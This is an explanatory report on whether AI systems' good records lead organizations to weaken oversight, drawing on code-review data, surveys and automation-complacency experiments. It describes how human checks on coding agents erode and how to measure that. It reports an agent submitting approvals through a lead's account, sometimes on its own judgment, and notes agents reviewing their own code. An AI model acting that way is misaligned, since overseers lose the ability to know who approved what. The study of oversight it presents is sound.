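# Does a strong track record lead organizations to withdraw scrutiny of AI systems?

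## How success can reduce scrutiny

Scrutiny of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is any checking of it by people or tools, from approving a single action to retesting the whole system long after its release. A system's track record is the known history of its successes and failures in use. When a system has worked well for months, the people around it have reasons to check it less. Some of those reasons are good, because checking costs money and a reliable system needs less of it. But a long run of success can also weaken checks that an organization still needs.

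The concern that success reduces scrutiny predates AI. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, an independent panel examined all five of BP's US refineries and warned that time without an accident "may contribute to a dangerous and growing sense of complacency" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *Success, complacency and failure*, 2016).

By definition, a track record includes only what is known, so it omits faults that nobody has found. A clean record therefore reflects both how well the system works and how hard people have looked for faults.

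### AI agents, pull requests and a running example

Much of the evidence comes from software engineering, where companies have given AI agents a large share of the work and keep detailed logs of who approved what. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents as systems that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to carry out many steps without a person programming or directing each one. A coding agent given a task such as fixing a bug reads the relevant files, edits them, runs tests and submits the result.

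A coding agent usually submits its work as a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code. A reviewer reads the changed lines, comments on them, and approves the change or sends it back. Wang (2026) writes in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that review serves to find problems before they reach users and to keep a team familiar with its own code. A senior engineer could once read code faster than a junior colleague could write it, as Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review*, so reviewers had time for both without anyone planning for it. Agents now write code far faster than people can read it.

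Suppose a company's coding agent submits 10,000 pull requests a month, and a person reviews each one at a cost of $20. Review then costs $200,000 a month, or $2.4 million a year. If an engineer's time costs $120 an hour, $20 buys ten minutes of reading, and the reviews fill the working hours of about ten people. This volume is realistic, since one Meta coding agent, RACER, was landing about 3,000 changes a week, or roughly 13,000 a month, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). The $20 covers only the reviewer's time. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that the average change at Google also takes about 60 minutes of work to get through review.

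### The forms of scrutiny and who pays for them

Reading pull requests is one form of scrutiny among several, and the bill for each form goes to a different party.

| Form | What happens | Who mostly pays |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of single actions | The agent stops and asks before it takes a risky step | The user, in time and interruptions |
| Review of outputs | A person or tool examines finished work before anyone relies on it | The organization using the system |
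| Sample audits | An auditor picks some finished items and examines them closely | The organization using the system, or an outside auditor's client |
| Monitoring | People or tools watch logs and alarms while the system runs | The team that operates the system |
| Pre-release testing and red-teaming | Testers measure the system's behavior; red-teamers deliberately attack or provoke it to find failures | The developer |
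| Re-evaluation | Testers examine the system again after its release or acceptance | Whoever decides to repeat the tests: developer, customer or public body |

Approvals and reviews cost more as the system does more work, while a round of release testing costs the same however much customers then use the system. An organization looking for savings will therefore tend to look first at approvals and reviews.

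The split also leaves gaps. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, but that almost all of it now falls to users, who click through so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. They add that thoroughly testing an agent's many-step behavior costs more than most deploying organizations can afford. These organizations have to rely on the system's track record, meaning the developer's tests and their own experience with it.

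### From a good record to less checking

A reviewer who has approved several hundred good changes expects the next one to be good too, and may read it faster. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI tools about times when they accepted output without careful evaluation. One described checking the system's work at first and then handing it over: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some participants deliberately checked less because the task mattered little, while others noticed the lapse only afterwards, typically when something went visibly wrong. One said they began verifying output again after discovering that an AI had cited an article that did not exist. Participants also described staying busy without evaluating anything, for example by approving commands they had not examined. The interviews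 describe how people experience this change, but they cannot establish how common it is, because eight of the 12 participants were students and the interviewers asked specifically about lapses.

Skill takes longer to recover than attention, which can return in a moment. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI system. Such a lawyer may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out, and even a careful review will then miss more than it once did. As the system performs better, it takes over more of the drafting, and its overseer gets less practice.

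Success can make review look like poor value for money. Suppose the reviewers in the running example catch 50 serious faults in the agent's first month, at a cost of $4,000 each. Half a year later they catch five in a month, at $40,000 each, and a manager can reasonably ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. But the figures would be the same whether the agent had become much more reliable or was making as many serious faults as before, with tired reviewers now missing most of them.

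Some companies have turned this reasoning into policy. According to *Running an AI-native engineering org* (Fung, 2026), people on the Anthropic team that builds the coding agent Claude Code used to review everything, but now review where expertise matters, such as legal risk and security-sensitive code. Fung, who directs the team's engineering, expects the balance to keep shifting as models improve and explicitly allows staff to "question and kill old processes".

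Meta has gone further and made the track record part of a formal rule. RACER follows runbooks, each a prepared set of instructions for one type of change. Adams and colleagues explain that a runbook can qualify to land changes without human review if, over the previous 60 days, it has caused no production incidents, engineers have reverted (undone) few of its changes, human reviewers have rejected few, and it has landed enough changes for these figures to be meaningful. Each change must still pass automated checks. Runbooks trusted for their strong records may land changes from the safest 50% on Meta's risk score, while others may land only those from the safest 20%. An explicit rule has a great advantage over habit, but this one's weak point is the rejection rate, which can also be low because reviewers are careless.

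Success can also reduce scrutiny through budgets. *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson's set of models of how organizations drift toward accidents, describes a loop that begins when a safety program reduces incidents. With fewer incidents to remind them, people become less aware of danger, and the organization moves investment from safety to performance. Pushing the system harder then creates new risks. In the running example, the $2.4 million review budget has to compete every year with problems that are newer and more visible than an agent that has caused no trouble. Marais and Leveson drew the loop from accident cases and did not measure how often it occurs.

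Exceptions can become routine without any decision about budgets or policy. Sociologists call this the normalization of deviance. People break a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they no longer see it as a breach. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to the companies that build AI systems. They stress that it can happen even when the people involved sincerely believe they are acting safely. In the running example, a team facing a Friday deadline might merge 200 changes without reading them. Nothing breaks, so the team does it again at the next deadline. A year later, the written rule still requires a reviewer for every change, but few people follow it.

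People can also forget that a check existed, which makes it harder for them to ask whether it should come back. In July 2026, Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, published a conversation with the Claude Code team in which one member, Thariq, recalled that he used to read the agent's permission requests, then said, "I don't even remember pressing yes and allow." The agent's "auto mode" felt as if it had always been there.

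### Three outcomes behind the same numbers

Suppose the company in the running example cuts human reviews from 10,000 a month to 1,000, saving $180,000 a month. An outsider sees only that people no longer review nine in ten changes. This may or may not be a problem, depending on what else changed.

The company may have removed the checks without good reason. The agent does the same work with the same access as before, and nobody has measured how many mistakes it makes or how many the reviewers were missing. The only argument for removing the checks is that recent months passed without apparent problems.

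Alternatively, the organization may have reduced its checks because the risk fell. It might have restricted the agent to editing documentation, or found through careful audits that the agent now makes far fewer mistakes. *Beyond Code Generation* recommends matching checks to risk. A dangerous change may need several kinds of test, a review by the code's owners and a trial release to a few users, while an edit to documentation may need very little. Meta's deterministic codemods are a clear example. These tools make one fully specified edit, such as replacing an old command with a new one, wherever it is needed. Engineers vet the tool once, and its changes then skip individual review.

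The remaining possibility is substitution, in which the company replaces one check with another. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a setting that sends approval requests to a separate AI reviewer when they would otherwise wait for a person. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the agent gains no new access. The Claude Code team has made a larger swap. Wang writes that the team moved most of the reading to machines and uses a classifier to decide whether a change needs zero, one or two human approvers, though some parts of the code always require a person. The stated aim is to cut human time without increasing reverts or incidents, because repairing the damage from bad code could use up the hours saved on review. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that engineers had to revert fell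 by more than 40%. This is good evidence that quality did not collapse, but weaker evidence about subtle faults, because engineers revert a change only after they notice a problem.

Replacing human review with automated review can increase scrutiny. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, 16% of the company's pull requests received substantive review comments before it introduced automated review, and 54% did afterwards. Automated review can also be worse than the human review it replaces. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code that those same agents wrote. An agent that misunderstood a task while writing the code may well misunderstand it again while reviewing. Human review also keeps people familiar with the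 code, which automated review would not do even if it found every bug.

The three outcomes are hard to distinguish on a dashboard, and one company can produce all of them at once. Meta's system uses automated replacements for human review on lower-risk code changes. Adams and colleagues found that engineers reverted these changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and that these changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But the system selects low-risk changes, so much of that difference would probably appear under any form of review.

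### Other causes of falling scrutiny

Scrutiny can fall at an organization whose AI system has an excellent record, for reasons that have nothing to do with the record.

Volume is the best documented of these causes, and it can reduce scrutiny whether or not the agents have done well. Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the length of each human-landed change more than doubled, with AI agents behind more than 80% of the growth. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Wang writes that the number of changes landing each day in Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem oversight saturation: agents produce more than people can examine, repeated requests exhaust the reviewers, and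 approval becomes a reflex.

Staff shortages also leave less time for each review. If three of the ten reviewers in the running example leave and the company does not replace them, the others have seven minutes for each change instead of ten. Cost alone can reduce scrutiny too, since a company that must save $100,000 a month can halve its reviews whatever the agent's record. Competition adds pressure to release quickly. Barkett and colleagues treat that pressure as separate from the false assurance that past success gives, and list two further mechanisms: divisions within a company that keep safety information from the people who could act on it, and outside overseers who lose their independence. They see all four operating at once in the leading AI developers. If they are right, it will be hard to tell how much of any decline in scrutiny comes from success.

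Studies of other industries have the same difficulty separating complacency from other causes. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), by Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler, found that a serious error pushed drug companies toward safety, but that the effect weakened with time. This is consistent with the idea that firms neglect safety after periods without errors. But UT Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* lists complacency after error-free periods alongside staff turnover, reorganization, investor pressure and new leadership, any of which could make a firm forget what it learned.

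A fall in scrutiny after a run of success does not show that success caused it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers approved more of AI agents' pull requests as the reviewers gained experience. It considers earned trust, workload and habit as explanations, but says that it cannot establish causality. The causes also affect one another. If a company gives more work to an agent that performs well, and the extra work overloads the reviewers, then success has reduced scrutiny by increasing their workload, even if no reviewer trusts the agent more than before.

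Reduced scrutiny can also make a track record look better. If the company in the running example cuts reviews from ten minutes to five because it is short of staff, reviewers will probably find fewer faults. With fewer faults on record, the agent appears to have improved. Anyone who looks at the figures later will see a good record alongside light checking, and may wrongly conclude that the good record led the company to check less.

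## Measuring whether checks have weakened

When reviewers reject few of an AI agent's changes, the agent may be reliable or the reviewers may have become careless. A company that suspects carelessness will probably look first at the rejection rate, because its review tool already logs it, but telling the two explanations apart takes other measurements, which few organizations collect.

### Why the approval rate is not enough

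In the running example, people review all 10,000 changes that the coding agent submits each month. They reject 3% in January and 1% in July. A manager could easily conclude that the agent now makes a third as many mistakes.

To check this, the manager needs the catch rate, the share of bad changes that reviewers stop when they look at them. The manager can estimate it by having someone place changes with known faults, called seeded errors, among the real ones and count how many the reviewers find. Suppose they found 60% of the seeded errors in January and 25% in July. If they catch real errors at the same rate and never reject a good change, dividing the rejection rate by the catch rate gives the share of changes that were bad. That is 3% ÷ 0.60 = 5% in January and 1% ÷ 0.25 = 4% in July.

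| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Changes rejected | 300 (3%) | 100 (1%) |
| Catch rate on seeded errors | 60% | 25% |
| Bad changes submitted (estimated) | 500 (5%) | 400 (4%) |
| Escaped errors (estimated) | 200 (2%) | 300 (3%) |

The agent improved, submitting a fifth fewer bad changes. But escaped errors, the bad changes that pass review, rose by half, from 200 to 300 a month.

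Without the seeded errors, the company could not have known this, because a 99% approval rate is consistent with very different numbers of missed bad changes. If reviewers had still caught 60% of bad changes in July, 100 rejections would mean about 167 bad changes, of which reviewers missed 67. If the agent had not improved at all, they would mean 500 bad changes, of which reviewers missed 400.

The estimate can be wrong in three ways. If the seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones, the true catch rate is lower and more errors are escaping. Reviewers also reject some good changes, which inflates the estimate. If 100 of January's 300 rejections were mistakes, the agent submitted about 333 bad changes that month, not 500. Finally, a small number of seeded errors gives only a rough catch rate. Reviewers with a true catch rate of 60% will usually find between 8 and 16 out of 20.

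A rise in rejections is just as ambiguous as a fall. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary, describes a Harvard study of 718 firms by Fiona Chen and James Stratton. After the firms adopted coding agents, reviewers' requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled, although the pull requests were no larger. This counts against the idea that reviewers everywhere approve agents' work without scrutiny. The increase could mean that the drafts got worse or that the reviewers got stricter, and the summary mentions that tighter approval rules after outages may explain part of it.

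### What to measure

Coverage is the share of a system's actions or outputs that anyone checks. It is easy to count, but people can easily overrate it. If a team reviews a random half of its changes and catches 60% of the bad ones it reads, it stops 30% of all bad changes. A team that reads every change but catches only 25% of the bad ones does more work and stops a smaller share.

Measured coverage also depends on what counts as a review and which projects an analyst includes. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) by AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found no recorded review for 61% of them. AI tools alone reviewed most of the rest, and the paper's counts imply that a person took part in reviewing only 16% of the total. In projects where the data also included human-written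 pull requests, however, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the human-written ones.

The effort behind each review is harder to observe. Tools record when a pull request opened and when the reviewer responded, but most of the time in between may be waiting, so a longer review doesn't prove closer reading. Osmani cites data from Faros, a company that sells engineering analytics, in which the median review took more than five times as long as before while the number of pull requests merged with no review rose by 31%.

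Very short review times are more telling. *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026), a study by Reviewsaur, which sells a review tool, found that 509 approvals across 77,949 merged pull requests came too soon for anyone to have read the changes. Such a short time identifies only the most blatant cases, since a reviewer can also leave a change open for an hour without reading it.

Review comments give some evidence of what a reviewer did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected use of AI in both early 2024 and mid-2026. But human comments per thousand changed lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 level on these pull requests, and to 36% on those with detectable AI use. An organization that tracked only the share of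 pull requests reviewed would have missed the decline in the first group.

Part of that fall may be harmless. The typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code, and a long stretch of routine code may need no more comments than a short one. Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures as a reason to investigate, and warn that stable figures do not show that reviewers understand the code.

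Comments also differ in how much scrutiny they reflect. Duma and colleagues classified 28% of human comments on agents' pull requests as instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test. They put most of the rest in a broad category that includes both detailed criticism and a bare "thanks". Fewer comments may mean that reviewers are paying less attention, or that the code is better and gives them less to criticize.

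Ordinary approval records can be badly wrong about whether a reviewer was independent of the author. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied Bashi AI, a London financial software startup where Manji is the technical lead. The company required approval from someone other than the author. From October 3, 2026, all 263 changes merged into the main codebase met this rule, excluding those from an automated updating tool. But for 71 of them, the only valid approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account. The agent was relaying Manji's decision in some cases and making the decision itself in others, and nobody recorded which. An auditor would see 71 ordinary approvals by the technical lead.

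Manji could see this in the agents' saved sessions, which most outside researchers cannot access. The remaining 192 changes are not a purely human comparison group either, because one of the two engineers who approved them also used AI agents to read changes and draft reviews, then checked the agents' findings and decided. A person working this way may catch an agent's false alarms but can easily miss the problems the agent missed.

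The catch rate comes closest to measuring whether a check works, but researchers cannot calculate it from public code archives because they do not know which approved changes were bad. An organization can calculate it by seeding its work with known errors and counting how many its reviewers catch. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and colleagues called oversight red-teaming, in which an organization directs an AI system to sabotage research and sees whether its normal oversight catches the attempt. Reviewers who are good at finding ordinary bugs may do much worse against deliberate sabotage, so an organization worried about both needs to measure the catch rate for each.

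Escaped errors show up as production incidents, customer complaints, reverted changes and bug fixes. An organization needs to track both their number and their rate per change. If an agent's output triples while the rate falls by half, users still encounter 50% more of these errors. Escaped errors are also slow to appear, and an organization finds fewer of them when its monitoring is weaker.

### Reviewers who approve more with experience

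The most direct evidence that individual reviewers change comes from Yu and colleagues. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents in popular public GitHub repositories. These people submitted 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025. Most of the agents' work came from GitHub Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor.

The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. From the first tenth to the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Approval rates are low because most of these reviews were comments without a verdict, which GitHub allows. Approvals rose less between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Overall, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same.

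Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code, down from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth to 0.79 in the latest, and the number of words in those comments fell by 28%. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose approval rate barely changed wrote about as many as before.

Yu and colleagues then looked at human-written pull requests in the same repositories to see whether reviewers had become more lenient with everyone. In January, reviewers approved agents' work less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%). By July, the rate for agents had risen to 41.7%. The rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1% by June, the last month with plenty of data, so general leniency looks unlikely. This comparison covers the whole pool of reviewers because only 26 people had enough reviews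 in both periods for the researchers to follow individually.

Other tests gave mixed results. The typical pull request did not get smaller, which makes it less likely that the agents were submitting easier work. In a statistical model, the reviewer's experience accounted for the rise and the date did not, but the two are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience as time passes. When the researchers split the results by agent, only the rise for Copilot was clearly larger than chance could explain.

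The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. Reviewers may still have been rushing despite the longer times. Yu and colleagues think that the pull requests probably spent longer in a queue and that reviewers spent less time reading them, but their data contain no measure of reading time.

The paper attributes these changes more to habit, helped along by workload, than to earned trust, on the grounds that a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more often but inspect just as closely. But a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent might sensibly inspect its work less, which weakens this argument. And if the agents were making fewer mistakes, a reviewer who read every line carefully would still approve more and comment less.

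Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no direct measure of code quality. All four main agents also received updates during 2025. In terms of the running example, they have good data on rejections and some on effort, but no catch rate. They show that experienced reviewers approved more and wrote less, but it is unknown whether these reviewers also missed more errors.

### Projects that review more of their agents' work

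Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a trend that seems to show checks becoming stronger. They sampled 3,000 public repositories in which both people and agents submitted pull requests, and retrieved the full history of 2,860 up to February 2026. In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of agents' accepted pull requests without any human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as the steady rate for human-written changes.

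Merging every agent pull request without review also became rarer. Among repositories with agent pull requests, 34% did this in May 2025 and 13% did by February 2026. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours. Projects that skipped review did so more often for agents' changes to tests (69%) than for their bug fixes (25%), which suggests that they chose what to review according to risk.

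Projects that had been using agents for longer checked a larger share of the agents' work. If a growing track record always led people to withdraw scrutiny, that share should have fallen over these months. It may have risen because early users tried agents casually, then set up normal procedures once the agents were contributing regularly. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they had no comparison group of projects without agents.

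The reviews themselves look thinner. Half of the agents' pull requests (50.2%) received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human-written ones. In another study, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments on average than human-written ones. These results are compatible, because a few long discussions can raise an average even when half of the pull requests receive no comments.

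Agarwal and colleagues also sorted merged pull requests by who took part in the review:

| Who reviewed the change | Agents' pull requests | Human-written pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No person | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who submitted it | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' changes get less independent review than human-written ones depends on how one treats the developer who asked the agent to do the work. If the agent is a tool and that developer is the author, someone else reviewed only 25% of agents' changes, compared with 48% of human-written ones. Treating the agent as the author lets the developer count as an independent reviewer, which raises the figure for agents' changes to 66%, above that for human-written ones. The first method is safer for an organization that relies on review to catch mistakes,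 since a developer who gave the agent a mistaken instruction may well overlook the same mistake in the result.

The results also depend on how the average is calculated. The table shows no human review for about a third of agents' pull requests because it gives each project equal weight and covers the whole period. The 14% figure pools all pull requests, so large projects dominate it, and it covers only the final months. Agarwal and colleagues say that equally defensible choices can reverse the direction of their findings, which is partly why they turned to building a theory of code review. Bodkin and colleagues found that the human review rate was about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detected AI use than for others, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally.

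### How both findings can be true

Agarwal and colleagues measured whether pull requests were reviewed, while Yu and colleagues measured what people did in the reviews they carried out, which leaves out pull requests that nobody reviewed. Agarwal and colleagues present their result as the opposite of the habituation that Yu and colleagues reported, but both findings can be true of the same project, because it can start reviewing everything its agents submit while each of its reviewers grows less thorough.

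Total scrutiny could rise while each review becomes less thorough. Suppose agents open 1,000 pull requests and each gets at most one review. If people review 500 and write an average of 1.01 comments per review, they write about 505 comments in total. If they review 860 and average 0.79, they write about 679. The numbers come from different projects, so this example shows only that the two trends can coexist.

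The two studies' periods barely overlap. Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, about when the decline in unreviewed changes begins in Agarwal and colleagues' data. Agents and the rules projects set for them changed a great deal in the following months. The samples also differ. Yu and colleagues selected people who repeatedly reviewed agents' work and so were the most likely to form habits. Agarwal and colleagues selected projects, including small ones with as few as ten stars (bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like), and counted reviews by anyone.

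Someone deciding how closely to watch an agent therefore can't assume that either trend will apply. But the studies give a good reason to track the coverage and depth of checks separately, because an organization could easily be pleased with its coverage while its checks become less thorough.

### Records from inside a company

Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, while companies have managers, deadlines and paid reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized software company's private records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

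By April 2026, the number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them was only 1.5 times its earlier level. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company therefore replaced some human review with automated review, but also used automated review as an additional check.

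Review depth fell along with coverage. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer dropped from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but the number of approvals they gave without comment roughly doubled.

The total number of changes also grew, so the percentages alone don't show how much reviewing staff did. If the earlier shares still held in early 2025, staff left written comments on about two-thirds more changes than before, while the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

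Waiting times were again a misleading guide to the company's review backlog. They fell overall because more changes skipped review with written human comments. At the 2025 peak, the slowest tenth of all pull requests took at least 66 hours, and this figure then came down. But among pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, longer than before the surge.

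Little of this looks like a response to the AI's track record. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that people were about as likely to review the AI-written ones as the others. A better explanation is the volume of changes, along with the company's decision to send some of them through AI review and automatic approval.

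Reverts are better evidence of escaped errors than the merge rate is. The company merged most pull requests throughout, but He and colleagues give this little weight, because lenient or automated review would keep the merge rate high whatever the quality of the code. Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. A sudden collapse in quality would probably have shown up in these figures.

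A smaller decline might not show up in such data. The number of reverts per developer rose even as their share fell, and neither reverts nor quick fixes capture faults that nobody has noticed. The rise in the running example, from 2% to 3% of changes, could easily go undetected for months. The company was also unusually keen on AI and gave its developers unlimited use of the tools, so review may have changed less at other firms.

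### What developers say about their reviews

Surveys reach many more companies, but they record what people say they do. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the LeadDev survey of November 2026. In that survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on agents to review the agents' own code. According to Kerner, 82% of the respondents also said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Many organizations must therefore be using an agent's review of its own work in addition to human review.

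The same survey gives reason to doubt how thorough the manual reviews are. 58% of respondents said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. About 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. That practice filters out false alarms but doesn't catch errors the tool missed.

Estimates of manual review vary with the question and the people who answer it. Harness, a software vendor, and LeadDev surveyed 500 engineering leaders for *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026), and 57% said that people review every line of AI-generated code. The leaders may be describing the official rule. Asked about reading every changed line in a diff (the list of changes), one of the two engineers at Manji's company reported usually reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line".

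Developers also say that they are stricter with AI. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Of these, 65% reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving the AI-written ones. If doubts remained, 44% would block an AI-written change, against 19% for a human-written one. Yet the reviewers whom Yu and colleagues observed ended up approving agents' work more readily than people's. The surveys and the logs cover different people and periods, but the contrast is a good reason to check a team's records before accepting its description of its own caution.

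Organizations often don't keep those records. In the LeadDev survey, 24% of respondents said their organizations track no code review metrics. More said their organizations track AI usage (30%) than defects that reach production (22%).

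## How reviewers change when a system is usually right

Researchers can rarely tell from logs of real reviews how many errors the reviewers missed. Experimenters can tell, because they decide when the system will fail and so know what people should have noticed. Psychologists began running such experiments long before AI agents existed, with the machines that run factories and aircraft.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

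The classic account of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). It deals mainly with industrial plants, where designers automate what they can and leave a human operator to monitor the automatic controls and take over if the controls fail. Bainbridge argued that people do this job badly. Earlier experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the equipment instead, but then someone must notice if the alarm stops working, and operators do not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

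Operators also struggle to judge a machine that does the job better than they could. When a company automates a decision because a computer can make it faster and use more information, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A reviewer who receives code faster than anyone can read it is in a similar position.

Bainbridge drew on earlier research and did not measure how far monitoring declines. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured this in two experiments, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people worked on a simulated flight for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share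 of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the variable one. This was the first experimental evidence that automation complacency, monitoring a system less closely because it is usually right, affects how well people perform. But for some participants the constant routine performed poorly, so steady performance seems to reduce attention even when it isn't especially good.

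When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Complacency therefore seems to depend on competing work. People have limited attention and give less of it to the part of the job that appears to need little supervision. In a 2010 review of the research that followed, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey also concluded that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not overcome it.

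An engineer who approves an agent's changes between meetings and other coding work is in the situation that produced complacency in the experiment. Someone who only reviews may stay more alert. But the participants used the system for only two hours, so the experiment cannot show how attention changes over months of reliable performance.

### Missing errors because they are rare

People can also miss errors because errors are rare, even when there is no automated system to trust. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first measured it in 2005 by asking people to search for a target and varying how often one was present. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

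The effect can apply separately to each kind of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a code reviewer who regularly catches an agent's common mistakes may still often miss its rarest ones.

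*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to examine what changes in searchers when targets are rare. People needed much more evidence before they reported a target, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change. The increase in evidence needed was not reliably smaller for professional screeners and radiologists than for novices.

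In code review, this means that a reviewer of a very reliable agent may still be able to recognize a fault but need a stronger reason to object. This is partly reasonable, because a vague suspicion is much more likely to be a false alarm when only one change in a hundred is bad than when half are.

The size of the shift is uncertain. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may mean journals favored striking results. The shift was also larger when people got feedback after every search, since most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Code reviewers seldom get such prompt feedback, so the laboratory results may overstate the shift among them. Caruso and colleagues also describe sorting tasks in which people who got no feedback shifted the other way, counting more things as targets when real ones became rare. A reviewer whose agent seldom makes serious mistakes might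 likewise start objecting to trivial ones.

A more reliable system can let fewer errors through even when reviewers miss a larger share of them. Wolfe's figures give a rough illustration for the 10,000 monthly changes in the running example. If half of the changes were bad, reviewers would miss 7% of 5,000, or 350. If only 1% were bad, they would miss 30% of 100, or 30, a drop of more than 90%. The company would still have a problem if the remaining errors were much more damaging, or if it was counting on reviewers to catch them at the old rate.

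The rarity of real errors also makes it harder to measure the catch rate by planting errors. If a manager plants an error in one of every 20 changes, errors are no longer rare, and reviewers may catch a larger share of them during the test than in their ordinary work.

### Telling complacency, rarity and fatigue apart

A complacent reviewer pays less attention to an agent's work because the agent has been reliable. The low-prevalence effect does not depend on that trust and can affect even a reviewer who examines every change and has no other tasks. Fatigue builds up with time on the work, whatever the agent's record, and should ease with rest.

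Seeded errors can help distinguish these causes. If reviewers catch far more of them on Monday morning than on Friday afternoon, fatigue is a likely cause. If they catch more when they have no other duties, competing work was probably drawing their attention away, as in the flight experiment. If neither timing nor workload makes a difference, but reviewers catch a larger share once bad changes become more common, the rarity of errors is a better explanation.

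Another reason older experiments on sustained attention are an imperfect guide to code review is that their participants watched for brief signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A pull request does too, so a reviewer who misses a fault could often have found it by looking longer. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses in searches for rare targets were hasty responses, which people corrected when given the chance.

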